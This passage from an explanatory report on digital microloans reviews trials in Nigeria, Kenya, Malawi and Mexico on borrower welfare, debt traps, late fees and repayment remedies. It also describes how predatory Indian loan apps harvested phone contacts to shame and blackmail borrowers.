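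Both designs usually measure the effect of being allowed to borrow. If an offer leads a quarter of people to take a loan they would not otherwise have had, and affects nobody else, the average effect on those borrowers is four times the measured average.

### The Nigerian trial

Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, report the first randomized trial of how digital loans affect borrowers' welfare. They worked with an app lender that Robinson and colleagues identify as Branch. The trial covered 46,937 people who installed the app between August 2019 and February 2020. The lender approved half of them regardless of credit score, unless it saw signs of fraud, and applied its normal score cut-off to the other half. It also set each approved applicant's first loan limit at random, between about $3 and $36.

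Loans typically ran for 28 days and cost 15–22% a month. The lender charged no late fee, but defaulters could not borrow again. The average first loan was about $15, and people borrowed about $56 in total over roughly three months. According to the lender's records, 7% of loans ended in default, but 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once because the average borrower took about three loans. In the survey, only 9% of people said they had defaulted, so their other answers about money may be unreliable too.

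The researchers analyzed phone surveys of 1,618 people, taken about three months after they installed the app. Random approval mattered mainly for applicants below the cut-off, since the lender would have approved the others anyway. Among those below it, approval raised borrowing from the lender by about $30 and reduced borrowing from friends and family. It also raised an index of well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. The index gives equal weight to life satisfaction and a nine-question depression test, and most of the gain came from fewer symptoms of depression.

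*Welfare Effects of Digital Credit*, the version Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues published in 2025, reports the same pattern. Well-being rose substantially among people the lender would otherwise have refused, but larger loans made no difference. The researchers found no significant effect on income, spending, the ability to cope with shocks or women's economic empowerment, and say they can rule out large effects.

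The gain in well-being, 0.28 standard deviations, is surprisingly large. J-PAL's *Welfare Impacts of Micro-Loans in Nigeria*, a summary from a network of researchers who run randomized trials, likens it to the effects of more expensive anti-poverty programs. Björkegren and colleagues cite an average gain of about 0.1 standard deviations from cash transfers worth $956, adjusted for local prices. The extra borrowing in Nigeria was worth $86 after the same adjustment, and borrowers were expected to repay it. The true effect may well be smaller than 0.28, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.49.

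Repeated rejection may also explain part of the gap by lowering the comparison group's mood, since applicants often tried again after the lender turned them down. This would fit the finding that approval mattered but the size of the loan did not. Björkegren and colleagues suggest other explanations, such as the relief of getting a small sum at the right moment or the security of knowing that one can borrow again. The trial's results cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

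About 86% of customers called the terms fair, and 94% did not regret borrowing. But an appendix table reports 68% for an item labeled "Better off without partner FSP", where "partner FSP" means the lender. Either the label is misleading or many customers had doubts that the other questions did not capture.

People also expected to borrow more than they did. On average, they estimated a 62% chance that they would try to borrow in the next month, but 42% took a loan. Björkegren and colleagues contrast this with American payday borrowers, who underestimate their future borrowing. However, some of the Nigerians may have tried to borrow and failed, so the gap is not clear evidence of self-control.

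The trial's biggest weakness is its low survey response. The *Pre-Analysis Plan* called for roughly 4,000 interviews, but the analysis includes only 1,618 people, or 3.4% of the applicants in the trial. Only 4,550 people replied to the text invitation, despite a reward of about $9.50 in airtime for completing the survey.

The researchers excluded another 439 people they had interviewed who had no credit score, usually because they had never opened the app or their data had not uploaded. This removed 31% of interviewees in the automatic-approval group but only 13% in the other group. Random assignment should have produced similar shares, so the exclusions may have removed different kinds of people from each group. The remaining groups were similar in age, education and most other measured traits, and the researchers reweighted the answers to account for different response rates, but the groups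 could still differ in ways that were not measured.

### The M-Shwari study

Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri (2019) used the cut-off design in *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*. Customers never see their M-Shwari score, so they have little chance to push it just over the cut-off. The researchers sampled 6,000 customers who had opened accounts in early 2015 and scored within about ten points of the cut-off. They reached 4,136 (69%) by phone between September 2016 and January 2017. Response rates were similar on both sides of the cut-off, as were traits such as age, schooling and earlier phone use.

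In the survey, 34% of people above the cut-off had an M-Shwari loan, compared with 21% of those below it, who could qualify later by saving with M-Shwari. In the bank's records, the gap was 24 percentage points, so some people evidently did not report their loans to the survey. This underreporting makes it less certain that M-Shwari replaced other credit, because the smaller rise in loans of any kind was also measured by the survey. Bharadwaj and colleagues found no fall in borrowing from banks, savings groups or informal lenders.

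Nearly 90% of households had suffered a shock in the previous six months, such as an illness, a theft or the loss of a job. About 68% of the affected households below the cut-off had gone without something as a result. The main finding is that access to M-Shwari reduced this share by 6.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 12), though most affected households with access still had to cut back.

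The loans had no clear effect on total consumption, savings or assets. There was weaker evidence that they helped households keep paying for education. The share of households with any education spending was about 6 percentage points higher above the cut-off, from a base of about 77%.

The effect on emergencies is large for loans that averaged about $5. If access helped only the additional 24% of people who borrowed, it would have reduced their chance of going without by about 26 percentage points (6.3 ÷ 0.24). The true effect may be near the bottom of the range, or people may cope better when they know they can borrow, even if they never do.

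Other studies have not confirmed the result. The Nigerian trial found almost no effect on the same measure, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as Kenya's. The Nigerian participants also had access for only about three months, whereas the Kenyans had held their accounts for more than a year and a half. A cut-off study of Kutchova in Malawi also found no effect on coping with shocks.

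Only about 15% of accounts had scores in the range studied, and Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Digital Credit on Kenyan Households' Resilience to Financial Shocks* cautions that other borrowers could fare differently. In a separate sample of later customers, total borrowing averaged about Sh8,300 across all customers, compared with Sh3,200 for those near the cut-off. The study therefore provides little evidence about M-Shwari's heaviest borrowers, who may gain or lose more from the loans.

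### The Kenyan app-lender study

*Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favorable results. The data came from Tala, according to The Standard's *Digital loans challenge credit norms, boost income*. Tala (2025) says the research has made it "more confident than ever" in its position as a financial platform.

From April 2018, to test its scoring model, the lender randomly approved a tiny share of the applicants it would have rejected based on their scores. The researchers received the data afterward. They matched 5,023 of the approved people with rejected applicants who had similar scores and had applied at about the same times. The approved borrowers took an average of 4.5 loans over about five months, at 15% for 27 days.

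The lender had not surveyed people about their lives in general, so Chen and colleagues relied mainly on data from their phones, along with the income and employment stated on loan applications. The table shows how much more each measure rose for approved borrowers than for rejected applicants. The last column comes from a second comparison of 10,155 pairs, using data the app collected monthly.

| Measure | People who applied again | Monthly app data |
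|---|---|---|
| Average sum of money mentioned in a text | 14.9% | 24.1% |
| Average M-Pesa balance | 8.2% | 4.4% |
| Cell towers passed in 30 days | 63.6% | 39.1% |
| Cities visited in 30 days | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| Text messages on the phone | 26.8% | – |
| Phone contacts | 2.9% | – |
| Stated monthly income | 20.8% | – |
| Likelihood of having work | 23.5% | – |

The 21% rise in income, which would be remarkable for loans averaging $36, comes from a comparison that includes only people who applied again. This restriction loses much of the benefit of random approval. The lender does not let defaulters reapply, so the approved group leaves out the borrowers the loans are most likely to have harmed.

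To see how much this could matter, suppose that the loans have no effect and that, among both approved and rejected applicants, 70 of every 100 people see their incomes rise by 10% and the other 30 see theirs fall by 20%. In the approved group, the 30 whose incomes fell default and disappear from the data, so the remaining borrowers show an average gain of 10%. If all the rejected applicants apply again, they show an average gain of 1%. The researchers would then overestimate the benefit of the loans by 9 percentage points.

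In their matching, Chen and colleagues also dropped rejected applicants from the comparison once the lender gave them a loan. Some of these people presumably qualified because their finances had improved, so leaving them out could make the rejected group look worse off.

The monthly app data are a useful check because people could appear in them without applying again, so the second comparison could include defaulters. It still showed gains over an average of 235 days. But the data stop if someone uninstalls the app, which borrowers who can't repay have good reason to do. The check also could not cover income or employment.

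### How far phone activity can stand for well-being

Chen and colleagues chose their phone measures because earlier researchers had found that richer people tend to travel more, have wider social networks and move more money. Phone records can therefore help estimate who is rich and who is poor, but it is much less certain that someone whose phone activity increases after a loan has become richer.

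Borrowing can create phone activity. A borrower gets an M-Pesa receipt by text for each repayment, and other lenders may text her too. The researchers removed messages from the lender being studied and those from the first 24 hours after an application, but this would not remove every message related to debt. A higher M-Pesa balance could also be unspent loan money.

Travel is similarly hard to interpret. A trader might visit more cities because business is good or because she has lost her regular customers. The average person in the main sample passed only 3.5 cell towers in 30 days, which suggests that the app recorded locations only occasionally. If it recorded them mainly when people opened the app, customers managing a loan would appear to travel more even if their movements had not changed.

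The income figures are more direct, but applicants reported them to a lender when asking for loans. Both groups had a reason to exaggerate, and experienced borrowers may have known better which answers would help. To test the phone measures properly, researchers could survey random samples of approved and rejected applicants before and after the loans, then check whether changes in phone activity match changes in spending or income.

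Chen and colleagues also found larger gains among people who had borrowed more. This is weak evidence that bigger loans help, because the lender offered more credit to customers who repaid, who may already have been doing better. In Nigeria, where first loan limits were random, a higher limit did not significantly improve well-being.

### Why rejected applicants can benefit

In Nigeria, the gain in well-being occurred among people the lender would normally have refused. The Kenyan app study provides weaker evidence of the same pattern. This is possible because a credit score predicts whether someone will repay a loan, and a loan can help even someone who does not repay it.

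A loan may do a borrower a lot of good even if she defaults. For example, a street vendor might borrow $15 for medicine and return to work sooner, but then be unable to repay because her rent is due.

Defaulting was also fairly cheap in the Nigerian trial. The lender charged no late fee, and defaulters kept what they had not repaid, though they lost access to future loans. Some of the borrowers' gain may therefore have come at the lender's expense. The trial supports the access view's claim that lenders refuse people whom a loan would help, but it does not show that a lender could serve these people without losing money. The Chinese lender that approved everyone in a random group of applicants lost about $109 per loan.

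In principle, a lender could try to predict who would benefit as well as who would repay. Robinson and colleagues describe theoretical work by Rolf and colleagues on balancing a lender's profit against its customers' welfare. The lender would need to approve some applicants at random, measure how everyone fared afterward, and get far more responses than the Nigerian survey did. In that survey, gains appeared larger for unemployed people and those with especially low scores, but the differences could easily have been due to chance.

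### What "no significant harm" can rule out

A finding of no significant effect means that the data are consistent with an effect of zero. If the confidence interval is wide, the data may also be consistent with sizable harm or benefit. The table shows 95% intervals calculated from the 2022 results for Nigerian applicants below the cut-off.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of approval | 95% confidence interval |
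|---|---|---|
| Well-being | +0.28 standard deviations | +0.07 to +0.49 |
| Coping with recent shocks | +0.01 standard deviations | −0.14 to +0.17 |
| Ability to handle a future emergency | −0.07 standard deviations | −0.26 to +0.12 |
| Women's economic empowerment | −0.09 standard deviations | −0.24 to +0.06 |
| Household spending in the past week | About +0.5% | −39% to +65% |

If the people who answered the survey are a fair sample, the trial is good evidence against average harm to well-being after three months, and a large average loss in the ability to cope with shocks is unlikely. The spending result is far less informative because the trial cannot rule out an average fall of a third, which would put a household in serious trouble. Björkegren and colleagues' claim to have ruled out large effects on spending is therefore too strong for the group whose access to credit changed most.

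Average well-being can also rise while a few people are severely harmed. Suppose the loans lowered well-being by two standard deviations for one person in 20 and raised it by 0.4 for everyone else. The average would still rise by 0.28, the same increase as in Nigeria. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the studies they review were too small to detect such uneven effects. Counting bad outcomes directly would help. For example, about 10% of people in the Nigerian survey had moderate or severe depression, and a larger trial could test whether loans raise or lower that share.

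Low survey response rates make rare harm even harder to find. Someone hiding from debt collectors is unlikely to answer a call from an unknown number or give an interview about borrowing. If a survey misses only a few such people, the average may barely change even though the survey has left out the worst cases.

Many harms also take longer than three months to appear. When the Nigerian researchers called, borrowers had yet to repay 46% of the credit they had received. First loans were small, but the lender's limits could eventually reach about $528. A customer who does well with a $15 loan may still get into trouble after a year of rising limits. The M-Shwari study covers a longer period, but many people below the cut-off also gained access during that time, so it mostly compares earlier access with later access.

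The comparison groups also had some access to credit. In the Nigerian group that faced the normal cut-off, 45% had a loan from another source. The trial therefore shows the effect of approval by one more lender in a market with many other options. It can't show what would happen if a government banned digital credit, or how borrowers fare when a dozen lenders approve them at once.

The lenders were also relatively reputable. The Kenyan app lender charged a single late fee of 8% and, according to Chen and colleagues, did not shame defaulters by contacting their friends and family. No trial has covered the abusive apps that shame defaulters this way.

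These limits help explain why descriptive studies report growing debt stress and mistreatment of borrowers while causal studies find no average harm, a contrast that Innovations for Poverty Action points out. Descriptive studies can include worse lenders and people who have borrowed for years, but they usually can't show how those people would have fared without the loans. Both findings can be true if small loans from reputable lenders are harmless or mildly helpful for most people, while other lenders or long-term borrowing seriously harm some.

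## How small loans turn into lasting debt, and what slows it

A small loan becomes lasting debt when the borrower has to keep borrowing to repay it. Surveys show that late payment is very common, but they don't show how many people are stuck borrowing this way. Changes to the timing of a loan, such as a slower payout or repayment in installments, have raised repayment in several studies. Teaching people about loan terms has helped much less, and in Malawi it led them to borrow more.

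### What counts as a debt trap

A borrower is in a debt trap if she has owed money continuously for six months, owes at least as much at the end of that period as at the start, and has used most of her new loans to pay off old ones. Researchers can test this definition, which is narrower than common usage, where "debt trap" can mean anything from one expensive loan to years of arrears. It excludes frequent borrowing alone and debts that shrink each month. The six-month period is arbitrary, but it is long enough to rule out one bad month or a single round of school fees.

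Whether a debt shrinks depends on the fee and on how much the borrower can pay from her income:

Debt next month = debt now × (1 + fee) − payment from income

Suppose three women each owe Sh1,000 and refinance whatever they still owe every month at 9%, the price of an M-Shwari loan including duty. The first can spare Sh200 a month, so she clears the debt in seven months and pays about Sh390 in fees. The second can spare Sh90, which only covers the fee, so after a year she has paid Sh1,080 and still owes Sh1,000. The third can spare Sh50 and owes about Sh1,800 after a year. All three repay every loan on time, so a lender that looks only at its own records would consider them all good customers.

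### How the debt grows

Late fees are the simplest way for a debt to grow. Some lenders stop adding them after a while, and the lender in the Nigerian trial charged none. Without new fees, an unpaid debt stops growing, though the borrower usually can't borrow from that lender again.

A loan from a second lender removes this protection. The borrower uses it to pay off the first loan and its fee, and the second lender then charges its own fee on the whole amount. Fees therefore compound even if neither lender charges a fee on its own fees. Capping each lender's late fees would not prevent this.

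Rising limits let customers refinance their debt with a single lender. Suppose a customer owes Sh1,090 on a loan of Sh1,000 and borrows Sh1,090 from a cousin for a day. She repays the lender, which raises her limit to Sh1,200. She borrows the full Sh1,200, repays her cousin and has Sh110 left, but now owes the lender Sh1,308. The lender records the first loan as successfully repaid and gains a repeat borrower, which it needs to make a profit.

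Quick re-borrowing is common. Burlando, Kuhn and Prina (2023), in *Too Fast, Too Furious?*, found that the median gap between loans at a Mexican digital lender was one day. They cite research by Carlson, who found the same gap at a Kenyan lender and concluded that some customers hurry through small loans to qualify for a large one on which they plan to default. A short gap can therefore mean either that a borrower needs money or that they plan to default on a later loan.

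A negative listing at a credit bureau makes it harder for a borrower to get out of expensive debt. Many Indonesian borrowers moved from digital loans to cheaper conventional ones, and a bad credit record can block that move. A listing does not itself increase a debt, though, and it may stop a borrower from adding to it, because some lenders will refuse her. Women's World Banking's *Overindebtedness* (2025) puts the number of Kenyans with negative listings over mobile loans at more than 7 million, which may include people whose listings have ended. Many of Kenya's listings were for debts under Sh500. Banning listings for such small debts would keep cheaper credit available, but it would also weaken one of the few penalties lenders have.

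### What surveys show about late payment and multiple loans

Women's World Banking, a nonprofit that promotes women's access to finance, also reports that 86% of borrowers in Kenya and 70% in Tanzania paid late or only in part during the previous year. Its summary omits the sample size and question wording, so it is unclear how late a payment had to be to count, or whether all the loans were digital.

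Frequent borrowing could help explain why the Kenyan figure is so high, because each loan is another chance to be late. If borrowers take one loan a month and pay 15% of loans late, 86% will be late at least once in a year (1 − 0.85^12 ≈ 0.86). This assumes that everyone is equally likely to be late and that one late payment does not make another more likely. The same 86% could also come from a population in which most borrowers are always behind.

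The number of loans people take can also be a poor guide to how much they borrow. Researchers in Malawi surveyed 3,996 mobile-money users by phone in late 2019 and early 2020 about borrowing from all sources over the previous three months. About 57% had taken airtime loans, averaging 6.5 each, but a typical airtime loan was worth 37 US cents, so 6.5 come to about $2.40. Only 1% had borrowed from a moneylender, but those loans averaged more than $700.

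To find debt traps, a survey would have to record what each person owes every lender now, what they owed six months ago, and how they used their latest loans. Women's World Banking estimates that 12 million adults in Southern Africa are overindebted and that three-quarters of them use loans for essentials such as food. This comes closer to identifying debt traps, but the organization's summary does not define overindebtedness or separate digital loans from other debts.

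### What a late loan cost in Malawi

In *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023) used records of 55,601 Kutchova loans from Airtel Malawi, covering July 2019 to May 2020. Borrowers repaid 38% of the loans in full and on time, 47% in full but late, 4% only in part, and 11% not at all.

Published accounts differ on the late fee. Airtel's terms and conditions listed it as 2.5% for every 15 days, up to three times. The loan records show that the lender charged 12.5% as soon as a loan was late and another 10% after 15 more days. The 12.5% was the advertised 2.5% penalty plus a second charge of the original 10% loan fee. If the lender had charged 12.5% three times, as Robinson and colleagues report, the total charge would have reached 47.5%, but the highest in the records was 32.5%.

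The table shows what a borrower owed on the smallest loan, 1,000 Malawian kwacha (MWK), or about $1.40.

| When she repaid | Total under the advertised terms | Total the lender charged |
|---|---|---|
| On time | MWK1,100 | MWK1,100 |
| Up to 15 days late | MWK1,125 | MWK1,225 |
| 15 to 30 days late | MWK1,150 | MWK1,325 |
| More than 30 days late | MWK1,175 | MWK1,325 |

A borrower who withdrew the loan as cash paid about MWK80 more, for a maximum of about MWK1,405. Airtel declared a loan in default after 45 days, apparently counted from the due date, and added no further fees.

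The fee was especially harsh on people who narrowly missed the deadline. Each loan fell due at an exact minute, 15 days after payout. If the borrower did not pay by then, Airtel added the 12.5% fee and tried to take the money from her mobile-money account. It recovered about a fifth of late loans in full within a day. Those borrowers evidently had the money and could have avoided the fee by paying slightly earlier. In more than half of late loans, the account held too little on the due date, but the borrower repaid in full later.

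Borrowers had little chance to learn the real late fee in advance. The phone menu for requesting a loan did not mention late fees, and borrowers saw the correct figure only in a text about a day before the deadline. Even the researchers learned it only when they received the loan records. In their survey of about 440 borrowers, 29% knew the basic fee, 47% knew the due date and 46% knew that there was a late fee. Nearly half of borrowers paid the late fee at least twice.

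Even so, Kutchova alone could not easily trap customers in debt. They had to repay one loan before taking another, and the fees eventually stopped. The average borrower paid $1.73 in late fees over about ten months, on loans totaling about $18. Younger and better-educated customers paid more in late fees, which suggests that many late payments came from inattention rather than poverty. No other phone company in Malawi offered a mobile-money loan at the time, so customers could not repay Kutchova with a loan from a competing phone company. Similar fees could do far more damage on $100 loans in a country with dozens of lenders.

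The lender had a strong reason to keep the late fee. In an earlier version of the paper, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2021) calculated that the lender would have lost money if it had charged only the advertised 2.5%. To earn as much without late fees, it would have needed a basic fee of about 19% instead of 10%, assuming that people borrowed and repaid as before. Late payers paid about 16 percentage points more than punctual ones on 47% of loans, and the lender would have to recover that money from the 85% of loans that people repaid in full. A lender could therefore be honest about its price and stay in business, but punctual borrowers would pay nearly twice as much, and some might stop borrowing.

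### Whether access to Kutchova harmed people

Brailovskaya and colleagues measured the effect of access to loans with the same cut-off method as the M-Shwari study. Access raised the average amount people borrowed from Kutchova by about $2.20. It also raised the share who said they were satisfied with their financial well-being by 12 percentage points, from 55% (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 20 points).

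This gain is suspiciously large. Access to the loans led about 38% of people in the survey to borrow, and their loans added up to about $6 per borrower. If only these borrowers benefited, access raised their satisfaction by more than 30 points. The researchers found no improvement in a broader index of financial security, which covers food, bills and preparation for emergencies. Almost nobody used the loans to cope with a shock. The median shock that required money cost $26, far more than a first loan could cover.

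The results are stronger evidence that loans this small do little harm on average than that they help borrowers. They are weaker evidence on whether people fell into debt elsewhere. The estimated effect on borrowing from other sources was close to zero, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of about $10 to a rise of about $13, compared with an average of $30.

Interviews with borrowers also show little sign of a debt trap. Only 12% said they had ever regretted a Kutchova loan. The system turned down requests when the lender ran short of money. Of 71 people asked what they did when this happened to them, about half cut back or gave up what they had planned to buy, and a quarter borrowed elsewhere. People who needed a new loan to repay an old one would have had more trouble going without.

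### Teaching borrowers the terms

Brailovskaya and colleagues tested whether teaching people the loan terms would help them pay on time. They randomly divided 26,467 newly eligible customers into four groups of about 6,600. One group received a 15-minute automated phone lesson and text messages about the terms. The lesson followed a shopkeeper deciding whether to buy stock with a digital loan, her savings or help from relatives. It explained the fees and warned that the lender might report defaulters to a credit bureau.

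Another group received only the text messages. A third received a three-minute call that mentioned Kutchova without explaining it, so the researchers could test whether a reminder alone would increase borrowing. The rest received nothing. About half the customers in the lesson group took the lesson, for which they earned MWK500 in airtime. The results below cover everyone in that group, so the effect on people who listened was probably about twice as large.

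| Outcome over nine months | Group that received nothing | Change in the lesson group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a loan | 40.6% | +1.9 points | +0.3 to +3.5 |
| Average amount borrowed | $6.58 | +$0.58 | +$0.06 to +$1.09 |
| Loans repaid in full and on time | 41.3% | +1.6 points | −0.8 to +4.0 |
| Customers in default | 19.7% | +1.6 points | +0.4 to +2.8 |

The lesson did teach people the terms. The share who knew about the 10% fee rose by 18 percentage points, from 30%. The texts alone had no clear effect on knowledge, which is discouraging for regulators who hope to inform borrowers by text.

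Knowing the terms did not clearly lead people to pay on time. The 2021 version of the paper said repayment improved slightly, and J-PAL's *Digital Credit Literacy Campaign in Malawi* reports both an improvement and no effect. In the 2023 version, the estimated improvement in on-time repayment is small enough that it could be due to chance. People in the lesson group were slightly less likely to leave any given loan entirely unpaid, but more of them ended up in default because they took more loans.

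The increase in borrowing surprised the researchers, who had expected a warning about costs to put people off. In an American experiment they cite, information about costs led payday borrowers to borrow less. In Malawi, about 65% of the people who took the lesson said it made Kutchova seem cheaper, and only 10% said the opposite. Those who said it seemed cheaper may have been comparing it with other expensive credit, such as loans from village savings groups, which charged about 21% for two months.

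The lesson also gave the wrong late fee, 2.5% instead of 12.5%, because the researchers had relied on Airtel's official terms. They doubt that this explains the extra borrowing, because most customers had not known about any late fee, and even 2.5% would have been bad news. That is reasonable, but we still don't know how people would have reacted to the true figure.

By chance, people in the lesson group were already 1.9 percentage points more likely to have borrowed before the lessons began. The researchers adjusted for earlier borrowing when they estimated the effects on loans and on-time repayment. They do not mention doing so for default, so part of the increase in default may reflect the earlier difference.

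The penalties for default were also milder than the lesson implied. Airtel threatened to report defaulters to a credit bureau, but as of January 2023 it had apparently reported nobody. The main penalty was losing access to Kutchova, and some people may have reasonably decided that keeping $1.40 was worth losing that access.

Marketing without lessons seems to have had worse results. On one day in July 2019, apparently because of an Airtel campaign, customers took more than 2,000 loans, compared with about 1,000 in a normal week. The lender lost about 10% of the money it lent in this surge. Lessons can reduce only the late fees that people pay because they misunderstand the terms. They don't help someone who knows the deadline but has no money, and they may add to her debts if they make borrowing more attractive.

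A trial in Mozambique should provide a better test of accurate information. AEA RCT Registry's *Digital Credit and Financial Behavior* (2026) describes a plan to interview about 1,400 market traders in Maputo about Txuna, a loan available through M-Pesa. Half of them, chosen at random, watch a video with the correct fees. It also explains that the debt stops growing after the deadline, that M-Pesa takes part of any money that enters a late borrower's account, and that unpaid loans are reported to the central bank's credit registry. The researchers ask traders about their beliefs before showing the video, so they can separate people who overestimated the loan's cost from people who underestimated it.

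The trial runs until June 30, 2027, and has no results yet. If 10% of traders would borrow within 90 days anyway, the trial can reliably detect only a change of 4.5 percentage points or more, which is over twice the effect in Malawi. Traders who see the video also get help checking whether they qualify for a loan, which could increase borrowing regardless of what they learn about the price.

### Slower payouts and better due dates

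Burlando and colleagues studied whether a Mexican lender's borrowers repaid more often when they had to wait longer for their money. The lender offered loans of $75–150 for 7 to 30 days, at annual rates of up to 479%. Its staff sent approved loans to the bank in batches at irregular hours, two to four times a day, so someone who applied just too late for one batch had to wait for the next. Borrowers did not know about the batches, so people who narrowly missed one should otherwise have been similar to people who narrowly made it.

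In an analysis of 11,512 loans, missing a batch added about ten hours to the wait, roughly doubling it, and raised repayment by 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 10). This reduced the default rate by about a fifth, from 27%. A loan counted as in default if the borrower had not fully repaid it by November 2019, more than five months after the last loan in the study.

This was not a randomized trial. The lender did not record the cut-off for each batch, so the researchers inferred it from the times when groups of loans went out. They excluded loans from the first 20 minutes after each estimated cut-off, where errors were most likely, and using other exclusion periods barely changed the result.

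Few people canceled their loans, and those who missed a batch were no more likely to cancel, so the improvement must have come from what people did after applying. Burlando and colleagues think that some borrowers used the delay to reconsider a purchase or discuss it with a spouse. In support of this, repayment rose among married people who had to wait overnight, but not among those whose money still came the same day. The lender did not record how people spent the money, so this explanation remains a guess.

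Less encouragingly, people who couldn't wait may have also borrowed from another lender, then used some of that money to repay this one. The effect was about 14 percentage points among borrowers with better credit scores, who could most easily borrow elsewhere, and only about 3 points among the rest. If so, the delay helped the lender collect its money but left its customers with more debt overall. Credit bureau data could show whether this happened.

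If the first explanation is right, a slower payout discourages the purchases that start the trap by leaving people unable to repay. That gives some support to holding late-night loan requests until morning. But these borrowers did not expect the delay, since the lender advertised loans in "minutes". If a regulator required a waiting period, people might apply earlier or turn to an illegal app that pays at once. Ten hours is also a long wait for someone who needs money for medicine.

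The lender itself would probably have gained from slower payouts, because customers who waited longer were more likely to repay each loan and did not appear less likely to borrow again. But a lender that slows down alone risks losing new customers to faster competitors.

A later due date can help people who are short of money only until payday. *Are Borrowers Paid to Repay?*, by Hu, Song and Yu, reports a field experiment with an Indonesian platform that added one or two days to randomly chosen loans after they had been approved. The extension raised the likelihood of repayment by 27% when it moved the due date past the borrower's payday, but made no difference when payday was far from the due date, so the extra time alone does not explain the improvement. The effect was larger for small loans and for people with low credit ratings or a record of late payment. Unlike a lesson about late fees,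 a better due date helps people who already know the terms. It is less useful to street traders and others without a regular payday.

### Payment plans for people in default

A lender that permanently bars borrowers who are months overdue gives them little reason to repay. Burlando, Kuhn and colleagues, in *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default*, tested two remedies with a digital lender in sub-Saharan Africa, among people whose loans were 90 to 150 days overdue. One was a plan to repay in four weekly installments, and the other was a message saying that customers could borrow again if they repaid. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive the plan, the message, both, or only general reminders. The trial's registration, *A Second Chance at Financial Inclusion* (Burlando, 2024), lists the country as Zambia and the planned sample as 4,500 borrowers, including 500 whom the lender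 would not contact.

The payment plan raised the share of people who paid anything from 16% to 25%. It also made people 41% more likely to settle the whole debt, though few still did. Reminders alone also helped, and they may account for up to 69% of the increase in settlement among people with a plan compared with people who heard nothing. A lender could therefore get much of the benefit from cheap text reminders alone.

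The message about future loans did not raise repayment on average, even though 59% of borrowers had believed that late repayment would permanently bar them from borrowing. It may also have increased stress and made people feel less financially secure, perhaps by reminding them of credit they could not get. Losing access to future loans may therefore be a weak incentive for people who are already months behind, many of whom may not have had the money to repay.

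An installment plan lets people pay off an old debt without finding the whole sum at once, which reduces the need to borrow from someone else. It also restores their access to credit, which can help or harm them. About 80% of those who repaid in full took another loan from the same lender. Among people in the installment group who borrowed again, about 80% repaid the new loan. If that group borrowed again at the same 80% rate, then about 80 of every 100 who cleared their debts took a new loan and about 16 defaulted again.

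## How loan apps in India used phone data to force repayment

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the operators of many loan apps in India began collecting debts by threatening to shame borrowers in front of their phone contacts. They copied contacts and photos from borrowers' phones around the time of the loan application, used them against borrowers who fell behind, and sometimes continued after the borrowers had paid. The experiments on borrowers' welfare did not include lenders like these, so the evidence comes from investigators, police, journalists and interviews with borrowers. Much of it is allegations rather than court findings.

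### From installation to blackmail

When the Enforcement Directorate (2021), India's anti-money-laundering agency, arrested the chief executive of Kudos Finance and Investment, a licensed finance company, it said app operators had used Kudos's license to lend small sums for 7 to 14 days. It said the operators took customers' contacts and media files, and that when a borrower did not pay, their call centers abused people throughout the borrower's contact list.

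In *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability*, Ramesh, Wang and colleagues (2022) interviewed 29 financially stressed users of loan apps, mainly in the southern states of Karnataka and Tamil Nadu. Several apps required access to photographs, contacts, location and financial text messages. Everyone interviewed had either granted such access without realizing it or was willing to grant it. Some thought only a person who meant to cheat would refuse.

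A loan app can copy a user's phone data before the user applies for a loan, and deleting the app does not delete the operator's copy. In *The Cost of Convenience*, Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026) tested loan apps from five other countries and found 37 that sent sensitive data to their operators as soon as a user opened them and granted access.

The operator then paid out less than the full loan amount. The apps in the Kudos case kept 15–25% as a "processing fee" and also charged interest. Repayment could be due within a week. Newslaundry's *Fraud, intimidation, suicide* (2023) describes seven-day loans on which collection calls began on day five, before repayment was due.

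If a borrower did not pay, callers contacted her relatives, friends and coworkers. Ramesh and colleagues report that lenders analyzed contact lists to identify the people closest to a borrower, presumably from entries such as "Mum" or "Boss", and sometimes picked the wrong people. Lenders did this over debts as small as Rs 2,000 (about $27). One man the researchers interviewed lost friends and then his job after a lender sent his photograph and details to people he knew.

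The Enforcement Directorate (2024) said in a case against a group of Chinese-owned lenders that collectors had altered photographs of borrowers and their families and sent them to the borrowers' contacts. Newslaundry (2022) reported on a man who borrowed Rs 3,000 (about $38) through an app called SnapIt. When he failed to repay, his contacts received texts with degrading sexual claims about the women in his family. He died by suicide 15 days after taking the loan.

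Some operators told borrowers to pay off one loan by borrowing from a related app, the Enforcement Directorate (2024) found when it investigated 242 apps named in police cases in the state of Telangana. In a second statement, on a prosecution arising from police cases around Hyderabad, the Enforcement Directorate (2024) said the related apps charged higher interest.

Even full repayment did not always end the abuse. BBC News' *Inside the deadly instant loan app scam that blackmails with nudes* (2023) reports the case of Bhoomi Sinhaa, a property lawyer in Mumbai. According to DESIblitz, collectors threatened to tell her 486 contacts that she was a thief. She borrowed from friends, family and more apps until she had repaid everything, but one lender kept calling and later sent a doctored nude picture of her to all her contacts.

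Sharma reports in *Mumbai Crime* that a 23-year-old man who had sought a loan of Rs 60,000 was allegedly extorted after he repaid it. Over 18 months, he allegedly made 255 payments to people who threatened to circulate altered photographs of his relatives. The payments totaled more than Rs 5.6 million, about 93 times the loan he had sought.

### What a one-week loan cost

The terms in the Kudos case imply a minimum price for a loan. Suppose a borrower signs for Rs 5,000 and repays exactly that on the due date. Her only cost is the fee the app kept from the payout, so she repays money she never received.

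| Fee kept by the app | Cash the borrower receives | Fee as a share of that cash | Yearly rate on a 7-day loan | Yearly rate on a 14-day loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (Rs 750) | Rs 4,250 | 18% | 920% | 460% |
| 25% (Rs 1,250) | Rs 3,750 | 33% | 1,740% | 870% |

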